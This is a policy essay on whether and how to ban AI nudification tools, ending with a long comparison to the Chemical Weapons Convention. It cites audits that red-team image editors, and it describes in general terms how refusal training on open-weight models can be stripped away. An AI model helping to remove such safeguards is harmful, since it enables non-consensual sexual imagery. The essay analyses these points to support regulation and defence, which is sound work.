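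A fixed technical standard would help. A regulator could test image editors on photographs of consenting volunteers and publish a limit on how often attempts to undress the volunteers may succeed. A provider that passed would be treated as compliant as long as it acted on reports of misuse. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can already show compliance in a similar way, by following official technical standards.

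Critics of a fixed test argue that companies will train their filters to pass it and neglect everything else. The regulator can publish the required score but keep some of the test prompts secret and replace them every year. The standard should also limit how many lawful requests a filter may refuse. Otherwise a provider could pass by blocking every picture of a person, as free speech critics predict.

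### Researchers

Another objection is that a ban takes generation tools away from researchers, who need fakes to build detectors and test safeguards, while abusers keep their copies. There is some evidence that researchers need up-to-date fakes, since leading detectors lost about half of their measured accuracy on those circulating in 2024.

The objection that a ban would hinder research is weaker for nudification. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 heavily cited papers on deepfake defence and found none with a defence designed for sexual images, so a ban would interrupt very little existing work. Researchers who start such work can mostly use a general image editor and photographs of volunteers.

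A badly drafted ban could stop research. Minnesota's law has no research exception, so a university that posted an experimental nudification model for 20 colleagues to download would in theory risk $10 million in penalties. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue, but the university's lawyers would probably forbid the project anyway. Britain and the EU provide some protection for people who test models for child abuse images.

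An exception for nudification research should let approved teams share models with each other. Exceptions to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, work badly because they don't allow this kind of sharing. The Act bans breaking digital locks and supplying tools for breaking them. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain acts, including good-faith security research, but the exemptions cover only breaking the lock, not supplying tools to others. A researcher may therefore have to build a tool alone even though a colleague has already built it.

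### Small companies

Filters, identity checks and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company makes a million pictures a year or a billion. At a hypothetical $500,000 a year, that is 50 cents a picture for the small company and 0.05 cents for the large one. The small company raises its prices or leaves the market. Large firms can also survive expensive mistakes. According to Minnesota's attorney general, SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses over Grok and other matters.

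The best evidence on whether regulation increases market concentration comes from data protection. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week the sites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15 per cent. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers. This suggests that regulation can increase concentration, but that the increase can be temporary. No comparable study exists for image generators, and the EU's ban is too new for one.

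The objection about cost to small firms applies more to safeguards than to bans. A ban on dedicated undressing apps costs honest start-ups nothing, because they don't sell them. Guarding general tools does cost money, and the EU requires it of large and small providers alike, although small ones face lower maximum fines. A regulator could reduce that cost by funding a good filter that anyone may use and by running the official test free for small firms.

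### The rights of the people in the pictures

Defenders of a ban answer these objections by appealing to a right to sexual privacy. The American law professor Danielle Citron argues in *Sexual Privacy* (2019) that people are free only if they can manage "the boundaries around our bodies and intimate activities". She considers this control necessary for equality as well as a private interest, because those who lose it are mainly women and minorities. On her account, there are free speech interests on both sides of the dispute, because women who have been targeted often withdraw from the internet and say less.

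Clare McGlynn, a British law professor who developed the term "image-based sexual abuse" with Erika Rackley, places these fakes on a continuum with other sexual violence. Victims she and her colleagues interviewed described a "social rupture", a break between their lives before and after. They also described the harm as constant, since a picture can reappear at any time.

The testimony in Minnesota fits this description. A man whom Jessica Guistolise had trusted for over 20 years used a family photo from her private Facebook account to make pornography of her, and did the same to more than 80 other women. She was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She told legislators that when she goes out to dinner, she looks around and wonders "who knows that I am one of them?" Megan Hurley, another of the women, missed two months of work and went into debt.

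xAI objects that making a picture is different from spreading it, and that the state has less reason to prevent the first. Minnesota replies that the injury to dignity happens "at the moment of nudification", whether or not anyone shares the result. If that is wrong, laws against sharing might be enough and a ban on tools would be excessive.

The state's claim seems too strong if it covers everything people do in private. Few people would prosecute a man for drawing his neighbour naked in a sketchbook he shows to nobody. But a realistic fake can pass for a photograph, and one careless or angry click can send it to everyone she knows. With an online service, a company also makes the picture and takes money for it. *Söderman* supports the state's view that the law can act before strangers see the image, because Sweden had to protect the girl even though her mother had destroyed the film.

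A right to control how others see one's body supports a ban on using software to undress strangers in photos, but it counts against Minnesota's ban on a woman using the same software on a picture of herself.

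## Open weights and whether a ban can be enforced

A ban can respect everyone's rights and still fail because people get the tool anyway. The fifth condition for a ban is that it cuts misuse by more than safeguards would. This is harder to meet once a capable model is public, because police can't delete it from every private computer. But a ban can still be enforced against undressing sites, which need a domain name, a server and usually a way to take payment. These sites draw tens of millions of visits a month, evidently from people who don't run a model at home.

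### Why nobody can recall a published model

Recalling an open-weight model is harder than recalling a car with faulty brakes, because the publisher usually doesn't know who has downloaded it, and the people it would most like to reach prefer the model as it is. Each download is a complete copy that works offline, so the publisher can't switch it off remotely. Deleting the original page doesn't help much either, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice.

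Someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. They can switch off the filters and train the model to stop refusing, because refusal training leaves most of the underlying ability in place.

Removing the safeguards from an open model takes some skill, but only one person needs to have it. Once that person posts the altered model, anyone can download it as easily as the original. A safeguard that stops 999 users in a thousand therefore works only until the remaining one shares the result. A ban can stop this sharing more easily than any other step, because it happens in public and usually on a company's servers.

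### Models made to copy one person

By the end of 2024, people were already sharing such files on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where hobbyists exchange image models. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Almost all of them were made to produce realistic pictures of a particular person.

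The models were downloaded about 430 times each on average. The hundred most popular, 97 of which copied women, accounted for less than a tenth of all downloads, so demand went well beyond a few film stars. More than 1,000 models had tags connecting the person they copied to Instagram, and one copied a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, the dominant host for open models. Of these, 2,083 copied an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and by December 44 per cent of the Flux add-ons posted on Civitai copied a real person.

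Most of the models were small add-on files, and many creators said they had made them with as few as 20 pictures. One video tutorial advertised a result in 15 minutes on an expensive gaming computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, but nobody in the study timed it. Even if the work takes a whole evening, a determined hobbyist could do it.

Hawkins and colleagues counted models rather than the fakes made with them. For ethical reasons they didn't run any of the models, so they had to infer what people wanted them for. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 77 had the tag "nude", but Civitai didn't allow sexual depictions of real people on its pages, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. The 14.9 million downloads don't show how many victims there were, because some downloaders surely wanted harmless pictures and a single download is enough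 to make any number of pictures.

In May 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from the payment companies it depended on. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had begun saving copies as soon as Civitai hinted at a change, and they posted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website lets people look up a deleted model and find its copy.

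Thousands of the deleted models were back online within weeks, but about nine in ten did not turn up on Hugging Face. Searching there for an actress's name won't find the ones that did, though the few hundred people in the archivists' chat group can find them easily. The purge still reduced access, because people can no longer come across the models while browsing and have to be prepared to look for them.

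It also had a cost. Two of the models that users rescued reproduce Vladimir Putin, and a satirist could have used them.

### What people ask an unfiltered editor to do

Besides storing files, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small web apps that users build and anyone can try in a browser, usually for free. Because these apps are hosted services, a filter could protect them much as it protects a commercial image editor.

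In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether the apps have filters. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. About 3 per cent of these checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's instructions or the uploaded photo.

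The researchers then tested the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked once, in plain words, for a topless version. Seven produced it. Because the researchers did not try to get around refusals, a persistent user might succeed with more than seven.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding, and recorded the requests. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. In one week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They used an AI model to sort the requests and checked some of its decisions by hand.

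| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing somebody recognisable, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. A user who gets an error is likely to reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts separately. Some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated, and a few may have been the users themselves.

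Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual purposes. It is doubtful that the figure is a lower bound for Hugging Face as a whole, because people whom well-known editors refuse have a reason to try an unknown one, while people who want to remove a background can choose from dozens of well-known editors. The audit still shows that a free, unfiltered editor attracts hundreds of requests to undress people within a week without advertising.

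Hugging Face has reportedly said that it isn't technically possible to filter requests or scan results across its whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan questioned this and asked whether the company had ever tried. In France, children's commissioner Sarah El Haïry referred the audit to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

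Hugging Face may be right that it can't read every request to 1.5 million apps that other people wrote, but it could test the apps. An August update to the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can make intimate images of people. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found apps that could. A host that ran such a check regularly could hide any app that failed it until the owner installed a filter. This wouldn't affect anyone who downloads the underlying model, but people who use a free web app mostly want to avoid the trouble of downloading one.

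### The first day of the EU ban

Nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December 2026, according to a joint analysis by the news outlet Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The web analytics company Similarweb estimates that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was one under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU.

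The Estonian site's closure may be a small sign that a ban works on operators within the EU's reach, although the site could have closed for another reason. Based on the traffic figures, about five-sixths of the visits would continue under an EU ban alone, even if every internet provider in the EU blocked these sites and no visitor got round the block.

The analysts also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight started generating a nude version before asking for money, and six showed the result for free. The sites' main precaution was a checkbox or pop-up where customers confirmed they had consent.

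An invented person isn't identifiable, though, so the test images didn't break the EU rule. An operator could claim that his site would have blocked a photograph of a real woman. That is hard to believe, but an authority that wants to fine him has to prove it false. Mantzarlis proposes either giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures or legally protecting testers who use real photographs donated for the purpose. The second idea is cheaper and doesn't require the operator's cooperation.

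Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research, but anyone can check whether the sites load. A more useful complaint, from a press release by Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026), is that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban. Ireland's AI Office, which covers the European headquarters of Google and Meta, was five months old. A count of open sites on the first day is therefore weak evidence of whether the ban can work, but a similar count in the summer of 2027 would be much stronger.

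### Companies that the sites depend on

The people behind undressing sites often hide, but they rely on companies that operate openly. Shultz and colleagues point out that the strongest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms, while the harm occurs mostly on small sites, many of them outside the EU. Pressure on search engines and app stores makes up for some of this gap, because these companies are large and have offices in Europe.

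**Domains and court orders.** Authorities can seize a site's domain name, which takes the address offline even if the owner is abroad. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. Shortly before publication, prosecutors in Manhattan seized eight of the domains, which ended the exposure of 19 of the politicians on those sites. The paper also found that the deepfake trade had moved to less visible places after earlier seizures of large sites. An owner can register a new name within minutes but loses the old one's visitors and search ranking.

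Orders against an operator achieve less. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind ClothOff, a well-known undressing service, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the order covered only its processing of Italian users' data. Undressing sites were still reachable from Italy fourteen months later.

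Offenders have little trouble finding undressing sites through search engines. In the Netherlands, Offlimits (2025) searched Google for an ordinary term, and the first results included pages that compared and promoted these sites. Google still lists domains after authorities seize them, so Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove all results for a seized domain automatically. This would cost little, and few people could object because the pages no longer work.

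Offlimits found no apps made specifically for creating nude images in Apple's or Google's app store, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. The same autumn, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that undressing tools often had apps there. Both findings can be true if the stores reject apps that advertise undressing but miss those that pose as something else. On 2 December, the European Commission sent both companies requests for information that ask, among other things, whether they assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women and how they keep minors from downloading illegal apps. Such requests are only the start of a case, so it is too early for results.

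**Advertising.** Meta's record is worse. Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram in about two months of autumn 2025, and more than 25,000 that year. Meta blocks searches for some obvious terms and has sued one advertiser, according to Marsh, but in December 2026 Mantzarlis still found ads for the platform behind one of the ten leading sites. Sellers can open a new advertising account more easily than they can build a new audience, so checking advertisers' identities before their first ad would probably achieve more than deleting ads one at a time.

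**Web services.** In 2025, five of the ten leading sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, and six let customers sign in with a Google account. The sites still relied on both companies a year later. A site that lost Cloudflare would be slower and exposed to attacks but would stay open, and it would lose a few impatient customers if Google withdrew its login.

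The Civitai case is the clearest success at any chokepoint. Civitai needed card payments, so payment companies were able to get it to delete 50,000 models without a court or a new law. A payment ban would have had little effect on the creators, since all the tips that users gave to models of celebrities came to roughly $1,500, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

Undressing sites should be even more vulnerable to losing card payments, since they exist to make money. The loss wouldn't stop their free pictures immediately, but it would remove the reason for offering them. Some sellers would move to cryptocurrency, which many casual customers don't have.

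The objection is that Visa and Mastercard would be deciding what people may publish, though nobody elected them and nobody can appeal their choices to a judge. Civitai's ban also covered lawful models of politicians. A public list of illegal services, with a right of appeal, would let payment companies act on a regulator's decision instead of their own. Shultz and colleagues suggest duties of care for app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars. Liability would be based on British law, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent certain crimes by people who act for it.

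None of this evidence shows that sites as a whole are losing customers. Indicator put traffic at more than 10 million visits for ten leading sites in October 2025 and 38 million for the ten largest in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, so the business may not have grown almost fourfold, but it clearly hasn't collapsed. However, hardly anybody had applied sustained pressure at these points before the EU ban began, apart from the payment companies' pressure on Civitai and a few seizures.

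### Leaving the ability out before release

A developer can also try to publish a model that lacks the ability from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on text models by removing material related to biological weapons from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

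Filtering protected those models more than ten times better than methods that developers apply after training. It is unlikely to protect image models as well, because a small add-on can teach them nudity and anyone can find the pictures to train the add-on.

Filtering training data can hurt honest users too. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. The company loosened the filter in the next version, two weeks later.

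Filtering training data may be more promising for child abuse imagery. Thorn, an American child protection organisation, advises developers to keep adult sexual images separate from pictures of children in their training data, because a generator can combine what it learns from each. If a developer removed every sexual picture from the training data of a model that draws children, the model would lose few defensible uses.

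The June 2026 audit suggests that developers of popular open editors haven't gone far in this direction. Two of the nine models didn't produce a topless picture when asked once. Bouchaud and Semenzin's test doesn't show whether those two lacked the ability or had only been trained to refuse, and refusal would be much easier to undo.

A filter on one model also achieves little while an unfiltered model of similar quality is available. At least two of the undressing sites that Mantzarlis examined sent customers' photos to what they labelled as one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Site operators will pick whichever open model restricts them least. Training data rules therefore need to cover nearly all developers of capable image models, in China as well as in Europe and the United States, whereas a payment company can put pressure on a single site.

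### Stopping casual users or buying time

Supporters of a ban that some people can evade argue that most people who misuse these tools aren't very determined. As evidence, the websites get tens of millions of visits a month, even though anyone with a good computer could run an open model for free without leaving a record on a stranger's server. The sites are also very easy to start using. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a new customer needs only an email address. A little inconvenience will put off people who come to the sites because they are so easy to use.

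Suppose that casual users do a share s of the harm, and that a ban stops a share r of theirs and a share q of the harm that determined users do. The ban then stops

b = s·r + (1 − s)·q

of all the harm. With invented figures, if casual users do 75 per cent of the harm, and a ban stops 60 per cent of that but only 5 per cent of the rest, it stops about 46 per cent overall. In the earlier example of a niche tool, a ban needed to stop 24.5 per cent to do better than safeguards that stopped 10 per cent, which is a plausible figure for safeguards on public weights. So this ban would be worth having. If the authorities neglected the chokepoints and the ban stopped only 30 per cent of casual misuse, it would stop just under 24 per cent overall and narrowly fail.

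Shultz's audit of national parliaments is evidence against this hopeful view. Countries with deepfake-specific laws showed no lower exposure than countries without them. Shultz reads this as a failure of enforcement, not of the laws themselves. The limits of the laws may also explain it, since they mostly punish people who share fakes and leave the tools alone, and Italian law can do little about a foreign site that shows Italian politicians. Or governments may have legislated because their politicians were already targets. The finding is a good reason to doubt laws against sharing, but it is little evidence about whether a ban on the tools, combined with pressure on the companies behind them, would work.

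The opposing view is that restrictions only delay the spread of a capability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues this about hacking and biological weapons in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced models of the day from rules aimed at a fixed level of ability. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

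A permanent ban on a fixed ability therefore has to cover more people and more machines every year. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium. Because soil contains traces of uranium, the authorities would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She concludes that such a ban would be ineffective and harmful to freedom.

Toner instead treats the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which a society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Hospitals could repair their computer systems, for example, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. She supports delaying the spread of an ability to give society more time to prepare, and she wants better forecasts so that preparation can start earlier. She admits the buffer may be too short if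 AI advances very fast.

The argument about falling costs also applies to image generators. If a law had stopped one company from publishing an open image editor that copies a face from a single photo, somebody else would have published one perhaps a year or two later.

But a restriction that some people evade is much more useful against fake nudes than against biological weapons. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, a ban that stops nine attackers out of ten may still fail to prevent a disaster. Fake nudes harm one victim at a time, so a ban that stops half of them spares about half of the victims. Enforcing a ban on fake nudes also needn't become as intrusive as Toner fears, because regulators can work through hosts, app stores and payment companies without searching people's homes.

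Delaying the technology also helps less against fake nudes than against fraud, because banks can use the time to prepare for better cloned voices and live face swaps, while victims of fake nudes have no similar defence to build. Governments and companies could best use any extra time before the next generation of open editors by requiring hosts to test what they publish and giving regulators the staff to check.

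IWF's *CSA partners from around the world join forces*, a joint appeal by child protection groups, argues that as long as undressing tools are legal and accessible anywhere, people will use them to harm children everywhere. The groups want governments to ban the tools within two years. A site in a country without a ban can serve customers in Europe, but it needs search results and advertisements to reach many of them, and card payments to charge them. A worldwide ban would help most with the hosts and developers that no large Western company can influence.

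Generators made for child abuse images are the main exception to leaving private computers alone. Pressure on websites won't reach offenders who run models at home. But if possessing such a generator is an offence, police can act on one they find on a suspect's disk, even if he has deleted every picture it made.

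## The ban on chemical weapons

Britain's new law forbids individuals to possess a generator of child abuse images. Governments accepted a similar rule for themselves in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which forbids them to make or keep poison gas. Earlier international law had forbidden only its use. Many of the chemicals that the treaty covers also go into ink, shampoo and plastics, so its drafters had to ban the weapons while still letting factories make the chemicals for these products.

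### Why a ban on use was not enough

After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It banned only their use, so a government could develop and stockpile new gases without breaking it. Many states, including Britain and France, also reserved the right to use gas against any state that used it first or had not joined. These reservations made the protocol closer to a promise not to use gas first, and they gave states a reason to keep stockpiles for retaliation. The protocol had no inspectors and no procedure for deciding whether a state had broken it.

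Italy gassed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Iraq, a member since 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. Iraq had bought much of the raw material for its mustard gas from foreign traders, and the protocol did not forbid those sales. By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. An army with full depots and trained crews can launch a gas attack within hours, and under a ban on use alone, other countries have no violation to object to until people have died.

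The convention bans the steps that lead to a chemical attack as well as the attack itself. According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's inspection body, members must never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons. They must also destroy their existing weapons, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. The ban applies "under any circumstances", which ends the old right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

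### The general purpose criterion

The drafters defined chemical weapons by purpose, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A list of forbidden substances would have been easy to evade, since a chemist can change a molecule slightly to make one that is not on the list. A ban on all poisonous chemicals would have closed most of the chemical industry.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, wherever it comes from. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military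 uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

The exception also applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A government can say that its nerve agent is for testing gas masks, but that takes only a few grams, so a hundred tonnes would not be consistent with that purpose. Inspectors can check whether the type and amount of a chemical fit the stated purpose without having to determine the government's intentions.

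The test is stricter for shells, bombs and other equipment, which count as chemical weapons even when empty if they are designed specifically to release toxic chemicals or for use with such munitions. A gas shell has no peaceful use that would justify an exception, much like an app sold for making fake nude images of strangers.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, but OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that these "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors use them to decide where to look. A chemical's schedule depends on how dangerous it is and how much industry needs it. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives examples from each schedule. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organisation carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025.

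| Group | Legitimate use | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Saxitoxin, used to test shellfish for poison | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, used in plastics | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals, not listed | Very wide | Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

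Controls are tightest for Schedule 1. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and produce no more than one tonne a year. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Most inspections went to plants that make unlisted chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of water-based ink and a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose an ink factory uses 15 tonnes of it a year. Under the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the factory's government must declare the site because it handles more than one tonne a year, and the site is open to inspection because it handles more than ten. The declaration gives the plant's address and capacity, how much of the chemical it made, used, imported and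 exported, and what it used the chemical for. The government reports the past year by the end of March and the next year's plans about two months before that year begins.

Inspectors can come up to twice a year with as little as 48 hours' notice and normally stay for at most 96 hours. They look at tanks, pipes and control equipment, check the records, and take samples to make sure the site holds no undeclared scheduled chemicals, such as mustard gas itself. The main check is whether the factory can account for all of the chemical it bought. If it bought 15 tonnes, its ink recipes account for 12, and one is left in the tank, the manager has to explain the other two.

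A workshop that uses 600 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year has nothing to declare. But if its owner makes a batch for a customer he knows wants it for mustard gas, the batch is a chemical weapon under Article II, however small it is. The law could reach suppliers even under the older rules. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who sold Iraq thiodiglycol in the 1980s, went to prison in the Netherlands for complicity in war crimes, though he was not convicted until 2005.

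Chlorine is the harder case because it is not in any schedule. Waterworks and plastics factories use so much of it that declaring it would be pointless. It becomes a chemical weapon when an air force puts a cylinder of it on a helicopter. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, demanded that Syria declare all its chemical weapons, including any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". This wording covers the cylinder on the helicopter but not the chlorine at a waterworks. But because civilian chlorine does not have to be declared, inspectors have no routine way to detect its diversion.

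The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare. Police may still use CS, the common tear gas, at a riot, but soldiers may not use the same gas against enemy troops in a trench.

### What the ban has achieved

By August 2025, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. The United States was the last declared holder to finish, on 7 July 2023. Fourteen countries had also declared 97 production facilities, and had destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. As of September 2025, 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not.

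Destroying the weapons took much longer than the treaty allowed. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the organisation from 2010 to 2018, recalls that the final deadline was in 2012 and the treaty gave no legal basis for extending it. After fierce debates, the members let the countries with the largest stockpiles continue in return for more transparency. No member left the treaty over the delay. Japan is still clearing the shells that its army abandoned in China, and had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026.

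Counting only declared weapons leaves out the worst failure, which was in Syria. Syria joined the ban in 2013 and handed over more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which the OPCW confirmed as destroyed by January 2016. But inspectors could never confirm that Syria's list was complete, and Syrian forces went on using gas. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, and chlorine barrel bombs in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. A January 2026 report added a seventh attributed attack, in which a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016 and injured 35 people. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but the government still did not open its stores.

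Inspectors learned how much Syria had hidden only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Evidence can be lost even when the government cooperates. When inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials told them somebody had taken the cylinders to a scrapyard on 24 December.

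Syria declared another production facility and two storage sites in June 2026, and the Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. A UN official told the Security Council that in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions from Syria whose destruction they had verified since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026, automatic transcript). Funding for this work is less secure than the inspectors' access. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

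Attackers have also used nerve agents against individuals. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. In 2018 somebody put a Novichok agent, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess came across the discarded poison months later and died. No schedule listed Novichok agents until 2019, when the members added them to Schedule 1, but the attack was already a breach under the general purpose criterion.

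The same thing happened with the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists once studied as a painkiller. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

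OPCW teams have confirmed CS gas in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, but their reports don't identify who brought it there. Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemicals systematically, including by dropping them from drones into trenches (Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*), and the OPCW notes a growing number of allegations against both sides. OPCW staff have a standing mandate to name culprits only for attacks in Syria, and member states would have to give them a mandate to do so elsewhere.

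Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in that member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. No member requested one in the treaty's first 28 years, not even in Syria. Governments may fear that the search will find nothing, or that the other country will demand an inspection in return.

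### Why most governments gave up gas

The ban has held partly because gas is a poor weapon against a well-equipped army. Wind can blow it back, and masks and suits protect against much of it, though the attacker's own troops have to wear them too. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and accurate missiles, and they agreed that year to destroy most of their chemical stocks. The breaches fit this explanation. The victims have mostly been civilians without masks, individual enemies of a government, or soldiers driven out of cover by tear gas.

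Limited military usefulness can't fully explain the ban on chemical weapons. Iraq found gas useful enough to use for years, and armies keep many weapons they rarely need. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the stigma attached to gas has an independent effect. Burning people with a flamethrower is hardly more humane than gassing them, but only gas became known as a weapon that civilised states don't use. Delegates at The Hague agreed in 1899 to ban shells for spreading asphyxiating gas, before armies had used them on any scale. States broke that promise in the First World War, but later governments kept treating gas as a separate category, and anyone who used it had to justify doing so.

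Syria and Russia denied the Syrian chemical attacks rather than defending them, which is good evidence that the stigma against chemical weapons still exists. But the stigma did not stop the Syrian government from gassing people when it thought it might lose a civil war.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different kind of explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections have to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but whatever they reveal can also help an enemy plan an attack. If m is the least openness that would expose cheating and n the most that a state can safely allow, an agreement is possible only if

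m ≤ n

They argue that no such level of openness exists for most weapons. For example, an inspector who counts a country's hidden missiles also learns where to bomb them.

The condition is easier to meet for chemicals. An inspector can check an ink factory's tanks and accounts without learning anything that would help an invader. He might learn a recipe worth money to a competitor, so the treaty provides for agreements for individual sites, limits on access, and strict confidentiality rules. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) calls these rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive. Inspecting a military base could reveal information useful to an invader, which may help explain why no country has used the challenge inspection.

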